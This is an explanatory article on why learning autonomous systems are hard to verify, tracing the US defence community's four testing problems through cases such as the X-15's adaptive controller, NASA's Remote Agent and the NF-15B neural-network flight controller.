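# Four problems that early autonomy researchers saw in adding learning to autonomous systems, and what became of them

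## What changes when an autonomous system learns

In May 2015 the Autonomy Community of Interest, a body that coordinated research on autonomous machines across the US Department of Defense, published four reasons why such machines are hard to test, and hardest when they learn. Its working group on testing set them out in the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), or the 2015 strategy for short:

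1. State-space explosion: the number of situations the machine can be in grows so fast that nobody can test them all.
2. Unpredictable environments: the machine has to work in conditions that its makers never tried.
3. Emergent behaviour: parts that each work as intended can together do something that nobody designed.
4. Human-machine interaction: people who work with the machine need to know when to rely on it, and testing alone can no longer settle that for them.

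The working group thought the most difficult part of an autonomous system was its "intelligent, learning, and adaptive software". Explaining why requires a few terms that engineers do not always distinguish.

### Automation, autonomy and learned components

The group acknowledged that people still disagreed about the meanings of "automation" and "autonomy", and it used working definitions in the 2015 strategy. Automation means that a machine carries out well-defined tasks with responses fixed in advance. Autonomy means that a machine can respond to situations "that were not pre-programmed or anticipated" before deployment.

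A delivery robot that carries parcels along pavements must stop for people. An automated version might have a laser rangefinder and a single rule, which is to brake if anything comes within two metres. The programmer chose the response beforehand, so the robot brakes the same way for a child, a lamp post and a drifting plastic bag. An autonomous version works out what is in front of it and where that thing is heading, then chooses whether to brake, slow down or go round. It must do this even when it meets something its engineers didn't anticipate, such as a carnival procession.

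The line between automation and autonomy is blurry. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a report that the working group drew on, includes a table comparing the two on seventeen traits. In the table, learning from feedback occurs "sometimes" in advanced automation and "usually" in advanced autonomy. Only two traits are listed as "never" occurring in automation: making value judgments, and behaving as experience dictates "rather than by design". The report warns that no single trait determines whether a machine is automated or autonomous.

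Autonomy does not require learning. A route planner that searches a map can find a way round an unforeseen obstacle using only rules that a programmer wrote. But rules for telling a person from a lamp post in a camera picture are extremely hard to write by hand, so the robot's makers train a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic steps governed by adjustable numbers called weights. They give it pictures already labelled "person" or "no person", and a training program makes small changes to the weights until the network's answers match the labels. The trained network is a learned component, which means a part of the system that gets its behaviour from data or experience, not from a programmer's rules.

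### Verification, validation and testing

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that a system meeting them does what its users need in the real world. The 2015 strategy summarizes the two as questions: "Did you build the system correctly?" and "Is it the right solution to the problem?"

Suppose the delivery robot is required to halt within one second when a person stands within three metres of its front bumper. Engineers verify the robot by showing that it does this. It may still fail validation. A wheelchair user might cross from the side, which the requirement does not cover, or the robot might halt so often in a busy shopping street that it fails to deliver its parcels.

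Testing, mathematical proof and reading the code all supply evidence for both. Testing means running the robot or a simulation of it and watching what happens. Tests cover only a sample of situations, as they did long before machines learned. The working group called it a "misguided assumption" that anyone exhaustively tests ordinary software. But an engineer can read ordinary software and judge which other situations a test result applies to. The automated robot has a single threshold at two metres, so a tester can learn most of what there is to know from a few trials on either side of it.

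A learned component removes that help. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, explains the difficulty in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Aircraft designers normally start from requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and then for each item in it, and justify every level against the one above. Training instead produces a network with perhaps thousands of weights that nobody can trace back to a requirement. In the delivery robot's detector, for example, no one can point to the weight that makes the robot stop for children.

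*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, describes a neural network for an aircraft fuel gauge. Engineers trained it on data from a detailed model relating sensor readings to fuel level, then fixed its weights. The network agreed well with the training data and with separate data kept for verification, but that was not enough. Because the network was nonlinear, its output might have jumped between two readings that each passed the test, so the engineers also needed a mathematical argument that the output stayed within bounds between the test points.

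### Adaptive, nondeterministic, or just too complex

The 2015 strategy conflates three properties: adaptation or learning, nondeterminism, and intractable complexity. Its entry on state-space explosion says that systems adapt or learn, and that "for this reason" their decisions are either nondeterministic or "intractably complex". Its glossary has a single entry for "Adaptive/Nondeterministic Systems", though the entry says that a nondeterministic system may not be adaptive. A machine can have any one of the three properties without the other two, and each needs a different remedy.

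An adaptive system changes its behaviour with experience. Wilkinson and colleagues call a system adaptive only if it uses feedback to do this. A robot would be adaptive in their sense if it measured how far it skidded at its last ten stops and adjusted its braking distance accordingly. A robot that doubles its braking distance when a sensor detects rain would not qualify, because an engineer worked out both distances beforehand and the robot just looks up the right one.

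A nondeterministic system can give different outputs for the same input, even when it starts from the same internal state. A robot that picks at random whether to dodge left or right is nondeterministic, but it may have the same odds of dodging left on its thousandth day as on its first. The skid-measuring robot learns, yet it can be deterministic. If two copies make the same ten stops, both arrive at the same braking distance. People confuse learning with nondeterminism because a tester who does not know a robot's history sees it brake at one distance in March and another in June, on what looks like the same street. Wilkinson and colleagues say that engineers can predict an adaptive system's performance only if they know its learning history. They found the words "deterministic" and "nondeterministic" so troublesome that they stopped using them after the section on terminology.

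Other systems are neither adaptive nor random but have too many possible inputs to list. Even a small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms. Nobody will ever check a detector's answers for all of them, even if it gives one fixed answer for each.

A trained network with fixed weights is not adaptive, but it is nearly always too complex to enumerate. Whether it is nondeterministic depends on the hardware and software that run it, not on learning. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Networks perform enormous numbers of such sums, and different chips and software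 libraries perform them in different orders. Repeated runs on one device typically agree exactly, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but two types of graphics processor need not use the same order.

For something like the delivery robot, the effect is usually small. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image-recognition network on four Raspberry Pi boards, which are cheap single-board computers, with three processor designs among them. When the boards used the same kind of software, the outputs for all 1,000 test images were identical to the last bit on every board. Switching one board to a different arithmetic library changed the output numbers for all 1,000 images but didn't change any of the predicted labels. Storing the network's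 numbers as 8-bit integers eliminated the numerical differences.

That result covers only one modest network tested on ordinary pictures. The same paper cites earlier work in which researchers built images close to the boundary between two labels and got different labels on different processors. A robot that brakes when its detector reports more than 90% confidence that a person is present could, on rare occasions, brake with one library and keep moving with another.

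Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, vary much more visibly. They normally pick each word at random from a list of likely ones, so they can answer the same question differently. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models served over the internet vary even with that random choice switched off. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the server handles each request in a batch with whatever other requests have just arrived. The size of the batch changes the order in which numbers are added, and the tiny differences that result build up until the model produces a different word. The model is nondeterministic, but it isn't adaptive, because its weights don't change.

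Engineers can considerably reduce nondeterminism in a fixed network by controlling the chip, the library and the number format. These controls don't reduce the number of possible images the network could receive. A robot can still hit someone if its detector is deterministic but consistently gives the wrong answer.

### Learning that continues in service

A robot can also keep learning after it leaves the factory. The FAA calls a component "learned AI" if its training stopped before use and "learning AI" if it keeps changing in operation. The second case is in-service learning, in which learning continues after deployment, so the system in use differs from the system tested. The change may be continuous or at intervals.

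Engineers want autonomous systems to learn because a robot that adjusts to its actual condition can be quicker and may also cope with damage that nobody planned for. A designer who has to set everything in advance leaves wide margins for worn brakes, wet leaves and overweight parcels, and those margins slow the robot even on dry days with new brakes.

The trouble is that certification, the step in which an approval authority formally accepts that a system meets its requirements, assumes that the system tested is the system used. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA, describes this assumption in civil aviation, where engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates.

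Suppose the makers test the delivery robot in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians and it stops every time. They ship it with learning switched on, and the learning program rewards quick deliveries as well as safe stops. The robot spends its first month in a business district where commuters step aside when they notice it. Braking late speeds up deliveries there without causing collisions, so the weights drift towards braking late. When a toddler wanders into its path and doesn't step aside, the robot may brake too late. The 10,000 tests don't rule this out, because they were run on the weights it had before it shipped. Fifty such robots in fifty districts would each end up with different weights, none of them tested. This can happen even when the learning program works correctly. More testing before release would not solve the problem, because the testers would have to check every set of weights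 the robot might learn.

Makers can freeze learning before deployment, which restores the assumption but makes the system less flexible. They can also collect data in service, retrain at the factory and issue a new fixed version. The FAA allows for this but requires new safety assurance for each version, which limits how often makers can release one. Software companies without that requirement can release versions more often. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, described how it retrains its model on users' interactions and releases a new version every five hours. Each version doesn't change after release, so a tester could in principle examine it, but the tests would have to finish within five hours, before the next version replaced it.

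If the robot's weights change while it is operating on the pavement, assurance has to cover the learning process. Wilkinson and colleagues consider the easiest case, in which the system adjusts a single number. Engineers set a safe range for the number, and a monitor restores a fixed value whenever it leaves that range. The engineers still have to show that the sudden jump back is harmless. The delivery robot could learn a braking distance this way, with a fixed minimum. When the whole control law adapts, Wilkinson and colleagues think such bounds may be infeasible, and there may be no backup if the adaptation becomes unstable.

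Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) went further in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of workshops. Instead of "design, verify, and deploy", they wanted engineers to verify provisionally and then keep re-checking their assumptions while the system runs. That is reasonable, but the approval authority must still decide how much provisional evidence is enough before the robot is first deployed.

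### The people who had to answer that question

The autonomy community worked for defence customers, who could not put off deciding whether a system was safe enough to use. In defence, a certification board examines the evidence from all the tests, and a senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The working group behind the 2015 strategy drew its members from the research laboratories of the Air Force, Army and Navy, and from test organisations such as the Army's Aberdeen Test Center. Roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University and engineers from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory also contributed. The wider Community of Interest had a separate group for how people and autonomous systems work together, which brought in human-factors research.

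NASA researchers faced the same barrier in civil aviation. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reviewed five decades of research into controllers that adjust themselves in flight. Controllers that truly learn had still not entered commercial use, which Jacklin attributed to the certification process.

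## Early experience with adaptive aircraft and self-directing spacecraft, 1961 to 2009

In December 1961 the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, flew for the first time with a controller that adjusted itself in flight. By 2009 NASA had also used a computer program to direct a spacecraft and flown a fighter jet with a neural network that learned in flight. Engineers on these projects encountered all four problems that the 2015 strategy listed, usually as faults in a particular machine.

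### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. The X-15's rocket engine then took it as high as 354,200 feet, where control surfaces have almost no air to push against, and it glided back to land. The change in air density made it hard to choose the gain, which is how far a controller moves the control surfaces for a given error in the aircraft's motion. A gain high enough for thin air can make the aircraft unstable in thick air.

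Pilots selected the gains on two of the three X-15s. The third had the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96, a controller that set its own gains. It compared the aircraft's rotation with how a simple model of a well-behaved aircraft would rotate given the same stick movement, and moved the control surfaces to reduce the difference.

The MH-96 set its gain much as a sound engineer turns up a microphone until the loudspeakers are about to howl. A control loop with too much gain oscillates at a characteristic frequency. The MH-96 filtered its own output to isolate that frequency and measured what was left. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the rule as:

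y = |filtered output| − k_set

Here k_set is the largest oscillation that the designers would accept. The controller lowered the gain when y was positive and raised it when y was negative. It therefore kept the gain close to the highest safe value without measuring the air outside.

The MH-96 adaptive control system worked well enough for 65 flights. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the X-15 with the MH-96 was better than the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, and that the system's designers had not needed accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics beforehand.

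But the rule treated any signal at the critical frequency as a sign of instability. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain that turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some of that frequency, and so drove the gain too low. A large, slow signal could instead saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, so that the gain rose until the loop became unstable. Gains away from the intended value were "the rule rather than the exception", although only extreme errors mattered.

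Some faults came from the way parts interacted, which the 2015 strategy would call emergent behaviour. The designers had tried the same concept on an F-101 fighter, but the X-15's mechanical controls had far more slack. When engineers connected the MH-96 to a full-size mockup of those controls, the pilot's stick shook, and they fixed the problem before flight. Later, on two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and the pitch controller had taken up all their available movement.

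Pilots tended to distrust the MH-96 at first and to value it with experience, but some distrusted it again after it had "bitten" them. An aircraft's nose normally drops as it slows down, but the MH-96 held the nose where it was, so the pilot lost a familiar warning. Thompson and Welsh say that such an aircraft feels solid until the pilot loses control. They attribute this to how the controller interpreted stick movements, and a non-adaptive controller could interpret them the same way.

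### The accident of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, who reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, write that a motor in a wing-tip experiment began arcing one minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Thompson and Welsh report that the electrical noise repeatedly drove the MH-96's gains too low and slowed their recovery.

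The aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams's main attitude instrument had two display modes, and the evidence suggests that he responded to it as if it were in the other. Ground control told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin. He came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

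Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to managers who did not require environmental tests of the experiment, and to an aircraft design and a ground control team that failed to alert Adams to malfunctions. They list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. The controller did not start the accident, but they conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, which removed whatever chance Adams had after the spin. They add that the oscillation would probably not have happened if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to.

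Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight in 2008, replacing the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller designed to be provably stable. The simulated aircraft recovered, and they concluded that with such a controller all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence. They modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, but Thompson and Welsh found that its main effect was on the gains. The simulation also did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin.

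*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as still the only one in aerospace in which a crew died on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. Research on adaptive control nevertheless diminished because of the crash, according to *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009). Researchers who continued put more effort into proving that an adaptive controller would stay stable.

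### Remote Agent and the error that testing missed

Remote Agent was a program that ran the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for parts of several days in May 1999. Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a list of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals instead, such as taking pictures for navigation or firing the ion engine. One part planned a schedule that met the goals. A second part, the executive, turned the schedule into commands and ran them. A third compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft, diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. The team tested Remote Agent with simulated failures, including a thruster valve stuck shut.

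Engineers wrote Remote Agent's models and rules, and it used them to choose sequences of commands that nobody had written in advance. This made it autonomous in the sense of the 2015 strategy, although it did not learn.

The executive ran many tasks at once, and its behaviour could depend on the order in which their steps ran. Even two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, too many to test by hand. In 1997 Klaus Havelund, Michael Lowry and John Penix at NASA's Ames Research Center translated part of the executive into a simplified model and checked it with a model checker, a program that searches all the states a model can reach. They found five errors in how tasks ran together, none of which the programmers had known about.

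A sixth mistake went undetected until 18 May 1999, a day into the experiment, when Remote Agent failed to shut down the ion engine as planned. Two tasks were each waiting for the other, a condition called deadlock. The model checker had found the same kind of mistake elsewhere, but the group had not modelled this part of the program. The deadlock required such unlikely timing that it had never appeared in ground tests. The team stopped the run and completed the experiment's objectives in a second run three days later.

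### The NF-15B: a neural network that learned in flight

In the mid-2000s NASA put a neural network into the flight controls of the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter with canards (small extra wings in front of the main ones). The network was meant to help a pilot keep control after unforeseen damage.

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes the controller's three stages. The first was a reference model, a set of equations for how an aircraft with good handling would respond to the pilot's stick. In pitch, for example, engineers chose how quickly the nose should respond and how soon any bobbing should die away. The second stage used simplified equations of the real aircraft to calculate which control-surface movements would produce the desired response. Because those equations were simplified, the third stage corrected the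 remaining error using its present size, accumulated total and rate of change.

The neural network added a further correction to the commands for pitch, roll and yaw. The pitch network had seven inputs: the pitch, roll and yaw commands, the present and accumulated pitch errors, the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, and a constant. It multiplied each input by a weight and added the results. NASA had removed the terms that multiplied inputs together, so the network was a set of seven adjustable gains, which made it far easier to analyse than the delivery robot's image detector.

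The weights changed 80 times a second. With its damping term in the standard form, the update rule is:

ΔW = −G (U_err B_a + L |U_err| W) Δt

- ΔW is the change in a weight, and W is its present value.
- G is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the weight changes.
- U_err is the error signal that drives learning. It is zero when the aircraft follows the reference model perfectly.
- B_a is the input that the weight multiplies.
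- L sets the strength of the damping, which pulls the weight back towards zero and limits its growth.
- Δt is the time step, 0.0125 seconds.

Suppose the error is 2, the input is 1, G is 0.1 and the weight starts at zero. The first step changes the weight by −0.1 × 2 × 1 × 0.0125, or −0.0025. If the error persists for a second and the damping is weak, the weight reaches about −0.2. The correction opposes the error and grows until the error shrinks.

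NASA limited the size of each weight and added dead zones, which were ranges of small errors that the network did not learn from. To choose these ranges, engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failures, noted the errors and set each dead zone at 120% of them.

#### Making the aircraft less stable

The canards normally moved in proportion to the angle at which the aircraft met the air. To imitate damage, engineers applied a multiplier to this movement. A multiplier of 1.0 changed nothing, and increasingly negative values made the aircraft less stable. Pilots first flew with multipliers from -0.5 to -1.75 without the network, then with multipliers as far as -1.5 with the network on.

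Bosworth reports two safety margins for each setting. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of an oscillation cycle, that a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The gain margin here is how far, in decibels, the loop's gain can fall before the loop becomes unstable.

| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, no adaptation | Gain margin, with adaptation | Phase margin, with adaptation |
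|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.50 | -5.3 dB | 47.3° | -6.3 dB | 47.1° |
| -1.00 | -3.1 dB | 41.3° | -6.5 dB | 47.3° |
| -1.25 | -2.5 dB | 27.6° | -4.6 dB | 41.3° |
| -1.50 | -1.7 dB | 17.4° | -5.0 dB | 46.3° |
| -1.75 | -0.6 dB | 12.4° | not flown | not flown |

Without adaptation, the aircraft became unstable if the gain fell by more than about 46% at the mildest setting, or about 7% at the most severe. At the -1.5 setting, the network restored nearly all of the lost phase margin. This is good evidence that adaptation can help, though Bosworth had no adaptive result for the most severe setting.

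The standard method for calculating the margins assumes that the controller doesn't change, so Bosworth fixed the weights at their average over the measuring manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. In flight, when a pilot repeated the manoeuvre at -1.5 without resetting the network, the weights kept changing and one hit its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the rising gain reduced its margin against faster oscillations. Bosworth warned that this could eventually make the airframe vibrate.

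The rule had no term for stability margin, so it reduced the measured error even when doing so used up the margin. The manoeuvre was deliberately extreme, but Bosworth thought that gusts or an abrupt reaction to a failure might have a similar effect.

#### When the pilot and the network both adapt

NASA also simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. With the left one fixed, a pull on the stick made the aircraft roll more than it pitched. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes tests in which two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10.

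The pilots adapted to the jammed surface before the network could. Without the network's adaptation, one pilot gave ratings of 6 and 5 on his first attempt with the jammed surface, but 3 and 3 on a later date. Both pilots had begun moving the stick diagonally without realising it. This left the network less to improve and also made pitch and roll errors rise and fall together, which could affect what the network learned.

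Pitch control generally improved with the network on. But the second pilot rated side-to-side tracking at 7 in two of the three versions of the failure, because his corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other, causing a rolling oscillation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced most of this to a single weight that carried roll commands into the pitch controls. A weight in the roll network could have cancelled the effect, but it hardly changed because the roll errors all fell within its dead zone, the range of errors too small to trigger learning.

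The engineers had chosen the dead zones to keep the network from reacting to harmless errors, but in this case they also blocked a correction that the pilot needed. A smaller dead zone would have helped this pilot but made the network more sensitive everywhere else. Testing the network alone would not have revealed the problem, which required the combination of a particular pilot, a particular failure and a formation task.

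### What made the flights acceptable, and what stayed unproved

NASA could fly the network without having to trust it. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) explains that the learning software ran on a single, separate computer, while the main flight controls ran on four redundant channels. Pilots chose from the cockpit when to engage the network. If the aircraft left a permitted range of speed, altitude or motion, it switched back to its conventional controller.

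Engineers assumed that the separate computer could fail at any moment and command a control surface to its extreme. When the network disengaged, the pilots would accept a jolt of no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways (1 g is the normal pull of gravity). A simple limit could not guarantee that the jolt would stay within those bounds. In one simulation the limit tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

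The team therefore built a "floating limiter", which placed a moving window around the network's command. The command could change at full speed inside the window, but the window itself could only drift slowly. If the command reached the edge, the limiter slowed it to the drift rate, stopped the network from learning and started a timer. If the command stayed at the edge until the timer ran out, which took a quarter of a second or less, the system switched back to the conventional controller. In the same simulation, the peak fell to about 2.3 g.

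To check this, the team simulated a failure of the learning computer at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs for each kind of simulated damage. Pilots flew only the conditions in which loads stayed within 80% of the aircraft's design limit, either in these runs or in follow-up runs with recorded pilot inputs.

This was a sensible way to run an experiment, but Burken and Larson say they verified the system by limiting the size of the network's commands. They had tried to prove stability mathematically, and the result "was not conclusive". Larson and colleagues cite a proof that the tracking error and the weights stay within bounds. Both statements can be true, because weights may stay within bounds without ever settling, and the bounds may be too loose to protect an airframe.

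Gupta, Guenther and colleagues worked on a different check, a tool that calculated the uncertainty in the network's output during flight. In simulation, the uncertainty jumped after a canard failure and shrank as the network adapted. Such a tool can indicate that the network is still learning, but low uncertainty does not show that the output is safe.

The NF-15B flights showed that engineers could contain a learning controller, but not that a damaged aircraft could depend on one. The limiter disengaged the network 14 times, and Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* attributes the safety disengagements to very aggressive flying by the pilots. These disengagements were harmless because NASA simulated all the damage in software, so the conventional controller took over an intact aircraft. A pilot with a real jammed stabilator might well fly aggressively, and would then lose the network's help when it was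 most needed.

NASA continued the work on an F/A-18 fighter, which kept its production control system as a backup. In flights around 2010 and 2011, pilots compared three adaptive controllers of increasing complexity, the simplest of which adjusted only a few numbers. When a simulated failure made roll commands disturb the aircraft's pitch, the most complex controller raised handling from the second-best standard level to the best. Handling generally improved with complexity, but engineers also had more to verify before a more complex controller could be certified.

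## How the list of four problems was drawn up, 2010 to 2015

NASA's engineers had to make each learning controller safe enough to fly. In May 2010 Werner Dahm, chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued that much the same difficulty was holding back the whole service. Over the next five years, committees and workshops developed his general warning into a list of four problems.

### An Air Force forecast, 2010

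Dahm made his argument in the U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), a plan for research up to 2030. The Air Force had commissioned such plans roughly once a decade since 1945, but this was the first in 15 years. Over nine months Dahm consulted four working groups, each with about a dozen members from the Air Force, intelligence agencies, industry and universities. The members gave individual opinions and did not try to agree, so the conclusions are Dahm's own.

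He wanted the Air Force to use far more autonomy because autonomous systems could reduce staff costs and react faster than human adversaries. He thought engineers already knew how to build systems much more autonomous than any in use, but lacked a way to show that such systems would behave as intended. He called this "the single greatest technical barrier" in the near to medium term.

Dahm argued that an adaptive system can receive so many combinations of inputs that it has "near-infinite" states, and that testers can try only "an insignificantly small fraction" of them. He concluded that such systems were "inherently unverifiable by today's methods", and that nobody could certify them for anything beyond comparatively trivial uses.

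A huge number of states is a serious obstacle to verification only if engineers can't easily read the program or prove that it works, as with the delivery robot's neural network. A program that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years, but an engineer can still verify it by reading it or proving that it works. The conclusion therefore needs a second premise, that the systems are hard to check in either of these ways. Dahm only hinted at this premise when he described the systems as "highly nonlinear".

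He estimated that the problem might take "a decade or more to solve", though elsewhere in the U.S. Air Force report he said it was reasonable to expect reliable methods within a decade if research increased. He also worried that other countries would field highly autonomous weapons without certifying them, and gain an advantage that the United States was denying itself.

In remarks published in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Over the Horizons* (2011), Dahm said that testing every possibility by "brute force" was "out of the question". Designers would have to write software that tests itself, and the Air Force would have to redefine what it meant by an adequately verified system. If it accepted "a tiny amount of risk", he said, verification would become "much more manageable".

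If some risk is acceptable, testers only need to show that dangerous behaviour is rare enough, not that no state is dangerous. They can estimate how rare it is from a sample. But Dahm gave no figure for a tiny risk, and the amount of testing needed depends heavily on that figure.

### The 2011 memo and the Defense Science Board

On 19 April 2011 the Secretary of Defense issued a memo that made autonomy one of seven priorities for research spending in fiscal years 2013 to 2017. According to the Department of Defense's 2015 strategy, officials responded by setting up a steering council for each priority, and the council for autonomy became the Autonomy Community of Interest. It formed working groups on human interaction with machines, teams of machines, machine perception and reasoning, and testing.

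A committee of independent advisers was studying autonomy at the same time. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the committee complained that the military was making too little use of proven methods, including machine learning. It noted that extracting knowledge from data had generally proved more effective than having engineers write it by hand. The leading vehicles in two driverless races run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had all relied extensively on learning. But commercial unmanned vehicles still ran almost entirely on hand-written software and could barely adapt to complex new surroundings.

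The Board acknowledged a limit to the racing results. One race crossed a desert, where the terrain was irregular but not much moved. The other was held in traffic in a city setting, but the vehicles had roads to follow. Most military vehicles have to cope with irregular terrain while also dealing with moving people or vehicles, some of which are hostile.

#### Why the test ranges were not ready

The Board also found that the military's testers were poorly prepared for the systems it wanted to encourage. Testers were used to running a scripted scenario repeatedly and comparing the measured response with a written specification. The Board pointed to the "difficulty" of defining test cases and expected results for systems that do not respond in one predictable way. If the delivery robot meets a parked bicycle, it may pass on the left, pass on the right or wait for the owner, and each could be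 correct. If the tester specified only one of these responses, the robot would fail the test for choosing another correct one.

Safety rules at the test ranges made this worse. Range staff typically confined an unmanned vehicle to an area calculated from its scripted path. If the vehicle left the path, they often aborted the test, and in many cases the termination system damaged or destroyed the vehicle. An autonomous vehicle could therefore be destroyed because it had found and taken a better route. Ranges had a more flexible method, which they used mostly for long-range missiles, but it required a good model of how the vehicle might behave, and nobody could yet model autonomous systems well enough.

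The armed forces had avoided the problem. The Board reported that no unmanned, autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release to the field, because commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan needed them urgently. Troops often learned to use the systems in combat.

The Board wanted testers to judge whether a system achieved its mission, and to predict its decisions using models that include estimates of their own uncertainty. Its example was IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and attached a confidence level to each answer. But the Board never connected its advice on learning with its advice on testing. Its discussion of learning covers problems such as the cost of labelling training data but not how to test the result, and its chapter on testing does not mention learning.

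#### People as part of the system

The Board insisted that every autonomous system has human supervisors at some level, so designers should consider the person and the machine together. It criticised the common argument that one person can run many drones because an air traffic controller safely handles many aircraft. The controller can rely on each aircraft's pilot to deal with emergencies, whereas a drone operator must switch from watching dots on a screen to flying a damaged aircraft whose condition may be unknown. The Board also wanted ways to measure how far users trust a system, and displays that show them the basis for its decisions.

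### From workshops to a list, 2013 and 2014

The testing group of the Community of Interest and a similar group at the Air Force Research Laboratory held several workshops in fiscal 2013, which ran from October 2012 to September 2013. They asked what makes autonomy hard to test, and the answers became the four problems. They also identified six gaps in engineering practice and test facilities that hinder testing.

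In 2014 the laboratory also published a year-long study, *Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Challenge Exploration*, by Clark, Kearns and colleagues. They expected trust to move from human operators to complex software, and called it a "daunting task" to quantify that trust and turn it into an argument for certification. They set out to sort the challenges into three to six areas, each with a list of possible approaches, so the list of four was partly a product of that format. Experts had grouped a larger set of difficulties under a few headings, which were not necessarily independent.

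The study and the strategy had people in common. Matthew Clark of the Air Force laboratory and his co-author Jim Overholt also helped lead groups in the Community of Interest, Clark the one on testing and Overholt the one on perception and reasoning. Outside readers have sometimes credited the list to the laboratory. For example, *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of machine learning in safety-critical systems written with Swedish carmakers in mind, took the four challenges from the report by Clark and colleagues.

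The National Research Council's study of civil aviation also appeared in 2014. The working group took its glossary entry on adaptive and nondeterministic systems from the study, and also used its argument about how regulators assess aircraft and crews. Regulators had always assessed the two separately, which worked because the crew supplied nearly all of the intelligence. The Council argued that this separation no longer makes sense once software supplies some of that intelligence. Even with a perfect method for verifying the software, regulators would still need "another approach" to assess the software and the crew together.

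### The four problems as the working group worded them

The working group published the list in May 2015, under the heading of "enduring problems".

**State-space explosion.** The working group wrote that the set of decisions an autonomous system can make is too large to search or test exhaustively, and that it grows exponentially "as all known conditions, factors, and interactions expand". Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce about a million combinations, and forty produce about a trillion. The group added that testers had no established measures of success for such systems and no baseline for comparison.

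**Unpredictable environments.** An autonomous system is meant to work in "unknown, untested environmental conditions". The 2015 strategy gives two reasons why this is hard. First, the environment may contain people or machines that react to the system. For example, pedestrians who discover that a delivery robot always stops may begin to walk straight in front of it, which they didn't do during the tests. Second, the system may remember past events. If a robot can meet ten kinds of situation, and its choice depends on the last five it met, a tester faces 100,000 possible sequences rather than ten cases. The working group thought that adaptive software could make machines less brittle, meaning less likely to fail when something new happens, but would require assuring the software's behaviour in countless conditions.

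**Emergent behaviour.** Interactions between systems, or between factors within a system, "may induce unintended consequences". The group asked how engineers could capture all the relevant interactions and limit harmful ones, both in the design and during operation. It also asked whether a test environment could ever be realistic enough to reveal behaviour arising from "small, seemingly insignificant factors". Finally, it questioned whether design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing a small set of informative tests, would work for a system whose decisions adapt.

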